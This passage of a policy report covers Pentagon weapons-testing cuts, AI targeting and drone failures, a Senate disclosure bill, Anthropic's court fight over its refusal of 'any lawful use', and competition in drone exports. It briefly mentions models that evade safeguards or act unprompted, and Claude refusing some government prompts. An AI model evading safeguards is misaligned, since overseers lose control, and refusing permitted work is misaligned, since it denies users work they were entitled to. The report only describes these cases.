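Fast-track programmes may be the largest gap. A procedure called the middle tier of acquisition lets the services skip some of the usual steps in developing a weapon. The test office received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its oversight of these programmes, yet only 15 were on its oversight list in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Its staff told GAO that the services could use the procedure to avoid some operational and live-fire tests, but did not say that any service had done so.

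The cuts come close to the definition of erosion because Hegseth gave speed as one of his reasons. He wrote that the functions he was removing affected the department's ability to "rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems to the warfighter". GAO found that the office lost both managers and people who assessed individual weapons. That counts against the defence Hegseth would offer, that the functions were redundant and so the troops lost no protection.

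Testing can become faster without becoming worse. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), acting director Carroll Quade promised to "accelerate rigorous" testing and overhaul the Pentagon's test policies. He wants to reduce or even eliminate the separation between tests by the manufacturer, the programme's engineers and operational testers. Faults are cheaper to repair when found early, and GAO recommends much the same practice. According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), GAO criticised the Pentagon's test policies in December 2025 for not fully following leading methods such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. With less separation between tests, however, an office with few staff may have to rely more on the manufacturer's own data.

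AI makes testing harder. In the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the Pentagon's developmental testers admit that comprehensive testing "has become challenging" for many AI systems and that the methods are "still emerging". Nobody can list every scene a drone's camera might record, so engineers can't test them all the way they can check a valve at every pressure it will meet. The Pentagon has responded with advice, including its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The operational test office had also prepared a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which it expected to publish by early fiscal year 2025, according to DOT&E's *Executive Summary*. The Pentagon was writing more detailed instructions for testing AI shortly before it cut most of the civilian posts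 in the operational test office, which oversees the final tests.

### Battle-management software

The best-documented case of haste is the Army's Next Generation Command and Control network, which connects soldiers, sensors and commanders. Anduril won a $100 million contract for a prototype, with Palantir and Microsoft among its partners, and said it had one working in a battlefield test eight weeks later. In a memo dated 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) quotes the memo: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing".

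Any authorised user could open all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system did not log what they did. One application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment. ExecutiveGov reported that Chiulli blamed an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot and said it had already dealt with the problems. Palantir said no one had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Chiulli's superior described the memo as part of finding and reducing such risks. The flaws were in security rather than accuracy, but they still affect reliability because an enemy could alter a map that a commander relies on.

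The Army then improved the system while speeding it up. In June 2026, the U.S. Army announced in *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) that the network was moving from prototypes to delivery. Officials now scan the software continuously, and their tools automatically isolated one suspicious application during recent testing. At an exercise in the Mojave Desert, some soldiers temporarily lost parts of the system because of connection problems, and others kept maps on whiteboards as a backup while they learned to use their tablets. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division was testing the network, called it "ready but not done", according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

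The case supports both sides. A rushed prototype had basic faults, but an official found them before the Army relied on it in a war. Fast development worked tolerably well because that official had the authority to withhold approval.

### Drones in trials

Much of the public evidence on drones concerns Anduril and comes from Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* and The Wall Street Journal's *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (2025). The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports the Journal's main findings. OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) covers boats from two other companies, Saronic and BlackSea.

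| System | Failure | Status of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Altius drone, November 2025 | Two crashed in separate Air Force tests, one of them from 8,000 feet | Documented in an Air Force test summary |
| Ghost drone, Ukraine, from 2022 | The first model struggled against Russian jamming | Alleged by four people familiar with the matter, though Anduril says everyone had problems with jamming |
| Ghost X drone, Germany, early 2025 | One spun out of control and crashed near soldiers | Documented in a video that Reuters verified |
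| Navy boats running Anduril's Lattice software, May 2025 | More than a dozen stopped automatically after failing to follow instructions | Reported by The Wall Street Journal |
| Saronic and BlackSea boats, 2025 | A software fault led to a collision, and a support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water | Reported in an AI-generated summary by the OECD |

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases. Anduril called them isolated examples among hundreds of tests and said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but it did not publish the results of those flights, and Reuters could not establish how many had failed. The company blamed the crash in Germany on a rotor, which it said it had repaired. The Army unit involved praised the drone's performance in cold, heat and high altitude.

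Tests are also meant to produce failures. Taiwan News explained that the Navy wants swarms of boats that operate without human command, whereas most of Ukraine's successful boats are steered remotely by a person. A programme with that aim will have more accidents, and a lack of reported accidents might mean the Navy was not testing the boats very hard.

It would be more worrying if the Pentagon bought a system regardless of its test results. On the day of the Altius demonstration, it announced another purchase of the drones for up to $50 million. But officials had probably settled the purchase before the test, and the contract included testing and training, so the timing is weak evidence that the Pentagon ignored the results. Regular publication of test results, including the number of attempts and failures, would let outsiders judge.

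### Error rates in targeting

Figures for targeting systems are even scarcer. In tests that are now at least two years old, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps managed 84%. Much of Maven's training data showed deserts, and it did worse in other terrain. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that it has improved the models' accuracy "to meet or exceed human detection", but gives no numbers there. Image recognition has advanced quickly, so the 60% figure may be far too low for the current system.

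Even a less accurate system can be valuable if it searches thousands of images that analysts would not have had time to open and a person checks what it finds. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that people always make the final decision to attack, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. The quality of that decision depends on how long they have. Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, ten times as many as would once have been possible, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. That is one target every 86 seconds, but many teams worked at once and planners had presumably prepared many of the targets in advance, so this average does not measure the time spent on each. Still, checking also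 has to become ten times faster to keep up, or else be less thorough.

On that first day, 28 February 2026, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 100 children. A preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible and traced the attack to outdated intelligence, according to press reports cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). The building had once been part of a military base, but a fence had separated it from the base for about ten years, and public satellite images showed a school's painted walls and sports field. According to Just Security, officers reportedly drew up the coordinates from the old record without comparing it with recent images. Five months later, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

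Two further claims are less certain. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Pentagon has not confirmed this. A model such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the school, according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, although some early reports blamed a chatbot. Senior officials did say that the campaign relied on Maven to identify its most important targets, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), but that does not establish what Maven contributed to this strike.

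If the reported findings are right, a test of the AI alone would have missed the fault. A model that recognizes images perfectly can still pass on a wrong label from an old database. Testers would have had to examine the whole process, including how often someone updates the records and whether officers have time to look at a recent photograph.

### The Senate's proposal

In September a Pentagon official urged caution, telling Vincent that the department should "not oversell where we are in the AI journey". In October Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill to make suppliers disclose more about their models. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026 would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the detailed rules.

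Under the bill, as Vincent sets it out, companies would have to report:

- who has access to their model weights and training;
- thefts of weights and other national security incidents, within 72 hours of discovery;
- serious vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour by a model, within seven days of finding that the problem is material;
- past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being told to.

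They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete. The ceilings of the 2025 agreements are above the bill's threshold, but the Pentagon initially committed far less to OpenAI and Anthropic, so whether the bill covers these agreements could depend on which figure counts.

The sponsors describe different problems. Gillibrand warned that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", while Banks spoke of adversaries stealing American technology. The reporting rules fit Banks's concern better. The Pentagon would learn sooner when a model behaved dangerously, but the rules would not set a maximum error rate or require a trial before deployment, and the accompanying guidance would be voluntary.

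GAO has suggested that Congress consider requiring the operational test office to oversee fast-track weapons programmes in some form. In the letter accompanying its June findings, GAO also asked whether the office has enough authority over its own staffing. Staffing matters because a supplier's fault report is of limited use to a buyer with too few people to investigate it.

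## What it costs a supplier to refuse: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Four frontier developers won Pentagon agreements in July 2025, and only Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" term. Its refusal is the best available test of whether a company can keep a limit that a powerful customer wants removed. Anthropic kept its limits and lost the customer, but most of the harm it feared came from penalties that went far beyond the lost contract. The courts disagree about whether those penalties were legal.

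### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic kept two of them, its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Both had been in its policy for Pentagon users from the start and were in force when the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael emailed each other draft contract language from December to early March, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

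Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to a statement by Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

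Judge Rita Lin, who later ruled on the case in San Francisco, thought the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. They are easier to reconcile than that suggests, since a military that depends on one supplier's product has the most to fear if it stops trusting that supplier. But the government's later conduct is harder to explain this way. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

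Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. President Trump responded the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation in a post that also forbade any company doing business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have covered work unrelated to military contracts, such as an Army boot supplier using Claude to write advertisements.

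Agencies acted within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and officials at the State Department were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In the meantime, with the United States at war with Iran, the Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying the model it had just declared a risk.

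### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two laws that define a supply-chain risk differently. The older one, Section 3252, covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It sends certain disputes directly to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, as the law firm Jones Walker explains, so Anthropic had to file two cases in different courts, which it did on 9 March.

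| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | Similar acts, but the last term is "manipulate" |
| Which court heard the case | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling | Suspended on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
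| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |

Lin's March injunction blocked the Section 3252 designation, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors. It left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose other suppliers by ordinary means. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. According to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. From then on, contractors could use Claude for other customers but not on Pentagon contracts.

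### Lin's ruling for Anthropic

In August, Lin ruled against the government on nearly every point. She found that Anthropic was not the kind of saboteur that Section 3252 describes, and that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from dealing with the company on unrelated work. The law also required Hegseth to conclude that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the Pentagon's records listed no alternatives it had considered, not even the obvious one of letting the contract lapse.

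She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Her best evidence was the four-page memo in which Michael justified the designation. He wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic used the negotiations for "public relations" and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. He dated the memo 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. Lin considered his reasons a pretext. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," she wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

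Anthropic lost one claim. Lin decided that it had not shown the president exceeded his constitutional powers, but she still ruled against the agencies that carried out his order.

### The appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit and joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 Act does not require a bad motive, because it covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

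Anthropic had replied that it has no remote switch and cannot reach a model after delivery. Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the opinion also noted that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In the best-documented case, in 2025, Anthropic's commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how the company fixed the problem.

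Katsas accepted that the Pentagon did not need to examine every contractor's every use of Claude before making "a clean break". He also excused its failure to give Anthropic advance notice. The company received the supporting documents on 19 March and objected, Hegseth rejected the objections on 3 June, and the court concluded that an earlier hearing would have made no difference. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's warning that military operations could fail if "overly constrained AI models" shut down unexpectedly. He left it to the president and the secretary to balance that risk against others.

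The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but on free speech the two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same timeline. For about two years, Anthropic had restricted military uses of Claude and campaigned for AI safety, and the Pentagon had not punished it for either. Lin inferred that the restrictions could not have caused the Pentagon's later action, while Katsas inferred that the advocacy could not have. In the long extract published in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas wrote that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic "refused to agree to a contract term the Department deemed essential".

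The timing doesn't show whether Lin or Katsas is right, because Anthropic refused the term and criticised it publicly in the same week. Hegseth threatened the designation over the contract term two days before Amodei's statement, which supports Katsas. But newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks by then, and Michael's memo gives publicity as a reason for the designation. A supplier that refused quietly might have lost only the contract if Lin is right, but quiet refusal would not have helped if Katsas is.

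Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", Bloomberg Government reported. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it means deliberate and deceptive subversion. In her view, Congress did not mean it to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She did not take up the free-speech question because she thought the statute alone decided the case.

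Her reading seems better suited to finding dangerous suppliers, because a saboteur would agree to any terms, while a company that writes its limits into a contract has warned the buyer. The majority's definition could also cover every leading AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon's supporters reply that even an honest supplier's system may be unavailable when a commander needs it. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. case, argued that a company cannot become "embedded in military systems while reserving a private veto over lawful operations." That is a strong reason to end the contract but a weaker one to bar every other contractor from using Claude on Pentagon work, although a contractor that relies on it could pass the same problem on to the military.

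On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later 17 former officials, including former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, supported the request. They pointed out that no other court can review designations under the 2018 Act, so the panel's reading governs every defence contractor in the country (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026).

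The full court had not acted by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. In three major cases since 2018, it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. Even if the court agrees to rehear the case, the designation will stay in force unless the judges suspend it.

### What the rivals accepted

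OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's post. The company said it had kept its own limits on three uses: mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two limits closely resemble those for which the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic.

The Pentagon could accept these limits from OpenAI because the company agreed to all lawful uses and tied the limits to existing law and Pentagon policy. For example, OpenAI's model may not independently direct an autonomous weapon where law or policy requires human control, so this limit could weaken if the Pentagon changed its policy. After critics objected to the surveillance terms, the two sides added wording in early March that ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. To enforce the limits, OpenAI relies on running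 its models in the cloud, its own safety filters, and the involvement of security-cleared employees.

In a leaked memo to staff, which the government submitted to the court, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was describing a rival on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, and Anthropic's own limits were only contractual. Anthropic had a firmer promise from the Pentagon, but OpenAI had a better chance of noticing and blocking misuse. OpenAI's approach may protect the public better if the filters stay on, but the Pentagon has asked it for models that rarely refuse.

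| Developer | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the break | Contract bans mass surveillance | Contract bans lethal autonomous warfare | Contract only |
| OpenAI | Contract bans intentional domestic surveillance, within existing law | Contract bans independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | Cloud access, its own filters and cleared staff |
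| Google | Agreement mentions a limit on mass surveillance | Agreement mentions a limit on weapons without proper human oversight | No veto, and Google must adjust its filters on request |
| xAI | None made public | None made public | Unknown |

Google signed in April, two months after the ultimatum, and by May the Pentagon had eight suppliers for its classified networks. Replacing Claude took longer. It had been the first frontier model on those networks, and other contractors had built it into their products. When the removal order's 180-day deadline passed at the start of September, about a tenth of the classified work still had to be moved, according to Michael.

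So the Pentagon could replace even a supplier with an unusually strong position, though it would take about half a year's work. That delay gave Anthropic some bargaining power. Michael's email of 4 March suggests he was still prepared to make a deal, and possibly to compromise on the wording. The next supplier to refuse will be easier to replace once several rivals are running on the same networks.

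### Losses and gains

Anthropic's estimates of the harm depended on how much of the government's action survived. Its head of public-sector sales had told the court that losing Pentagon business alone would cost $150 million a year. If all the measures took effect, the company also expected revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon to fall by 50 to 100%, contributing to a total loss of several billion dollars in 2026. Anthropic had a reason to choose high figures, but the government did not rebut these larger estimates.

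Some of the damage was immediate. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask how the measures affected them. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court that their members had seen "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen", and that some had to rebuild products that contained Anthropic's technology. These customers had to guess how far the ban reached, and the cautious ones assumed it applied broadly.

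Lin suspended the widest measures after 27 days, so nobody knows how accurate the larger estimate was. The designation under the 2018 Act stayed in force, and Anthropic probably did lose work directly from the Pentagon. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, but the government argued before Lin that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts.

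Anthropic also gained consumers during the dispute, and its revenue kept growing, to about $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third. At the third-quarter rate, it took in more in a day than it had expected from the Pentagon in a year.

This growth does not show that the refusal was good for business. Anthropic released new models during the same months, demand for AI was rising everywhere, and revenue might have grown even faster without the dispute. In court, the government cited the company's rising valuation as evidence that it had suffered little. Lin replied that this reflected her own injunction, which had kept most of the penalties from taking effect. The figures show that Anthropic could survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, but they give little indication of what would have happened if every defence contractor had been forced to drop Claude.

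### A lost sale and a penalty

The usual argument about competition is that a supplier who refuses a customer loses the sale to someone less scrupulous. OpenAI replaced Anthropic within hours, so the Pentagon still had frontier AI, and it got the contract term it wanted. The effect on the two uses Anthropic had forbidden is less clear. Anthropic's stand may have made it easier for OpenAI to ask for limits of its own, or led OpenAI's customers and staff to demand them. If OpenAI's limits hold, replacing Anthropic did the public less harm than the argument predicts, but outsiders cannot check what happens on a classified network.

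The case is a poor test of how companies respond to ordinary commercial pressure, because the sale was so small. A developer that earned half its revenue from the Pentagon might have given way. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic dropped a different commitment in the same week. Its rewritten safety framework, which left out the earlier promise to pause, took effect on the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum. There is no evidence that the two events were connected, but keeping that promise could have made Anthropic fall behind the frontier, while the two commitments it kept directly affected only a tiny part of its sales.

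But the penalties threatened for keeping its limits could have cost Anthropic far more than losing the contract. Most of the pressure therefore came from what the government might do as a regulator and as a customer of other companies, and little came from the chance that a rival would take the contract. A private buyer could not have ordered Anthropic's other customers to leave. Anthropic held its position despite that threat, which is considerable evidence that a company can keep a limit when its leaders care enough about it. However, this is only one company, its sales to other customers were growing fast, and a court intervened within a month.

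The penalty also makes it harder to tell why other suppliers act as they do. Google might have signed its classified agreement because it wanted the business, because it thought the government should set the limits, or because it feared the same penalty. Henderson warned that Anthropic's presumed replacement would now have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

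## Does rivalry between arms-exporting powers lower standards?

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI took its place within hours. When a state refuses to sell a weapon, the buyer can usually find another supplier too, though it takes longer. The United States refused to sell armed drones to most buyers for years, and China and later Turkey sold to many of them. Washington then loosened its rules, partly to win back the business. There is much less evidence about weapons that use AI to find their targets.

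### Why states sell weapons

Arms exports earn money and make weapons cheaper for the seller's own forces. Suppose a drone costs $1 billion to develop and $10 million apiece to build. If the seller's air force buys 50, each costs $30 million. If foreign customers buy another 50 and share the development cost equally, the price falls to $20 million and the air force saves $500 million. Countries with smaller armed forces need foreign orders more, so Turkey and Israel have a stronger reason than the United States to approve export sales.

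Arms sales also give the seller influence over the buyer. The buyer needs spare parts, ammunition, training and software for as long as it uses the weapon, and the seller can threaten to withhold them. Pakistan got 80% of its imported major weapons from China in 2021–25, and India got 40% from Russia, according to *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026), a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

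India's World summarises research by Michael Boyle and Wojtek Wolfe, who sort drone exporters by motive. Hegemonic exporters want influence over the buyer, industrial exporters want profit, and restrictive exporters sell only to trusted allies. In this scheme China and Turkey are hegemonic, Israel is industrial and the United States, at least for drones, has been restrictive.

A rival exporter can undo a seller's caution by supplying the buyers that the seller refuses. Rivalry also weakens the conditions on sales that do go ahead, because a threat to cut off spare parts matters less to a customer that could buy a whole new fleet elsewhere.

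George and colleagues counted 66 states that exported major weapons in 2021–25. The table gives the shares of those that matter most here.

| Exporter | Share of exports, 2016–20 | Share, 2021–25 | Change in volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36% | 42% | +27% |
| France | 8.8% | 9.8% | +21% |
| Russia | 21% | 6.8% | −64% |
| China | 5.5% | 5.6% | +11% |
| Israel | 3.1% | 4.4% | +56% |
| Turkey | 0.9% | 1.8% | +122% |

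The United States is not losing the arms trade as a whole, so any competitive reason it may have to relax its standards applies to particular products, especially drones.

### Armed drones, 2011 to 2019

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement among 35 states to limit the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Its strictest category includes any missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Members accept "a strong presumption to deny" exports in this category, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). When seven governments founded the regime in 1987, most drones were targets for missile tests or made short surveillance flights. The same rule later applied to the American Reaper, a drone that can circle for hours, fire missiles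 and fly home.

China is not a member, but it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines, and it claims that the drones it exports fall just below the threshold.

Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. The political scientists Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann counted 18 countries that obtained them between 2011 and 2019, in an article Al Majalla republished as *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*. Eleven of the 18 bought from China, and nine of those eleven were not democracies. The United States sold armed drones to one country, France.

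*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) uses data from 1994 to 2019 to test whether China's entry into the market changed which countries got armed drones. Until 2010, a country's type of government made no significant difference to whether it sought or obtained them. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to do both, which the researchers attribute to China's entry. Democracies gained less from China's entry because they had other potential suppliers.

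This explanation depends heavily on timing, and 2011 was also the year of the Arab uprisings, which gave several authoritarian governments new reasons to want armed drones. But China's sales to Iraq, Egypt and Saudi Arabia support it, because all three were close defence partners of the United States and would ordinarily have bought from American suppliers. Justin Bronk, a military researcher, says in *The Drone Dealer* (Binder, 2021) that countries wanting armed drones "only had one choice: China".

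American restraint was narrower than this suggests. The United States was willing to sell drones, but seldom armed ones and seldom to countries outside its alliances. SIPRI's database records 294 transfers of military drones, armed and unarmed, between 2001 and 2023. Israel made 101, the United States 82, Turkey 42 and China 39. Nearly half of the American transfers went to NATO allies.

### Washington loosens its rule

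In April 2018 the U.S. government replaced President Obama's drone export policy with one meant to "avoid ceding export opportunities to competitors" where it thought its own restrictions unwarranted. It had already begun asking its partners in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to relax the rule for some drones. When they did not agree, it reinterpreted the rule itself in July 2020, moving selected drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour into the regime's less strict category. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* gives the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk as examples. President Biden kept the change.

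The State Department went further on 15 September 2025, when it began treating large drones like fighter jets such as the F-16, according to *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Gordon, 2025). Officials now judge each export request on its merits, under the general policy on conventional weapons, instead of starting from a presumption of refusal.

The U.S. government gave commercial reasons for the change, telling Congress that it would open new markets. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that an official told Reuters the United States would become the leading supplier of drones "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". The most immediate sale at stake was to Saudi Arabia, which had requested more than 100 Reaper drones.

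The United States eroded its commitment by weakening it, and said it did so to avoid losing sales. Few cases in arms control are as well documented. But the change was also partly a correction. A fighter jet is faster than a Reaper and carries more, yet the MTCR exempts crewed aircraft, so the United States could sell F-16s to a Gulf state while its own rule called for refusing the drone. Studies by RAND in 2014 and 2018 played down the danger that buyers would turn drones into cruise missiles. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* goes further, arguing that spreading American drones and missiles to chosen partners is "part of the solution".

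Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, worried that if the United States exempted drones because armies now use them in ordinary wars, another government could use the same argument to exempt ballistic missiles with conventional warheads. His objection is hard to dismiss, because a voluntary regime relies on its members not making such exemptions, and the United States had the most to lose of any member if the regime collapsed.

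The MTCR's barrier to selling large American drones weakened in 2025, but the MTCR never governed how buyers treat civilians. Those conditions come from other American laws and policies, many of which remain. A buyer of a large American drone needs permission to pass it on and must consult Washington periodically about its use. The American government can also inspect what the buyer does with it.

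### Conditions of use

Under its 2015 policy, the United States required drone buyers to follow international humanitarian and human rights law and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. Even France at one point needed American permission to deploy its armed Reapers. China attached fewer conditions. Xu Guangyu, a retired Chinese general, saw an advantage in the fact that China does not "make demands over other governments' status and internal policies".

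Between 2011 and 2019, the typical armed drone on the export market came with weaker conditions than an American one would have had, although neither the United States nor China lowered its standards over that time. China had started with looser standards and gained customers. A scrupulous AI developer fears the same effect when it leaves a contract to a rival.

Turkey has since overtaken China and leads in drone exports, with the United States third, according to Center for a New American Security data cited in *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025). *Turkey’s drone diplomacy*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes a "no-questions-asked" export policy that could damage Turkey's reputation if buyers commit war crimes.

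Turkish officials would dispute that description. Mustafa Murat Şeker, deputy head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said in 2024 that exported drones carry trackers to show whether a buyer has moved them or sold them on. İsmail Demir, the agency's former head, said they also have a "kill switch". The drone maker Baykar has ruled out sales to India because it supplies Pakistan. These are real controls, but they mostly protect Turkey and its friends. They would not necessarily prevent a buyer from bombing its own villages with a properly registered drone.

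Competition does seem to have improved the drones. Analysts told Crisis Group, which studies armed conflicts, that Chinese and Iranian drones are cheaper than Turkish ones but less precise and less able to fly long missions at high altitude. They thought Turkey's combination of price and performance gave it an edge. Pakistan, long a loyal buyer of Chinese drones, began buying Turkish ones in 2021. Buyers in this market reward reliability, as businesses that use AI models do, but a government that wants to use drones without restrictions will see a seller's ethical conditions as a drawback. Greater precision may spare some civilians if the buyer is trying to avoid harming them.

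Easier American exports could now strengthen or weaken the conditions on how buyers use drones. More of Saudi Arabia's fleet will come under American monitoring if it buys Reapers instead of Chinese drones, but buying both would simply give it more drones. Washington may also hesitate to punish misuse by a customer it has just won from a competitor. Its record with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is not encouraging. In 2020, the Trump administration approved a sale of armed drones to the UAE while the country was operating Chinese ones in Libya in breach of a United Nations arms embargo. The deal later stalled.

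More than forty states now operate large armed drones, and 22 of them acquired theirs after the start of 2021, according to *Proliferation of armed drones continues apace resulting in numerous civilian casualties* by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against the use of armed drones. Fifteen states have used such drones for strikes inside their own borders, more than have struck targets in other countries.

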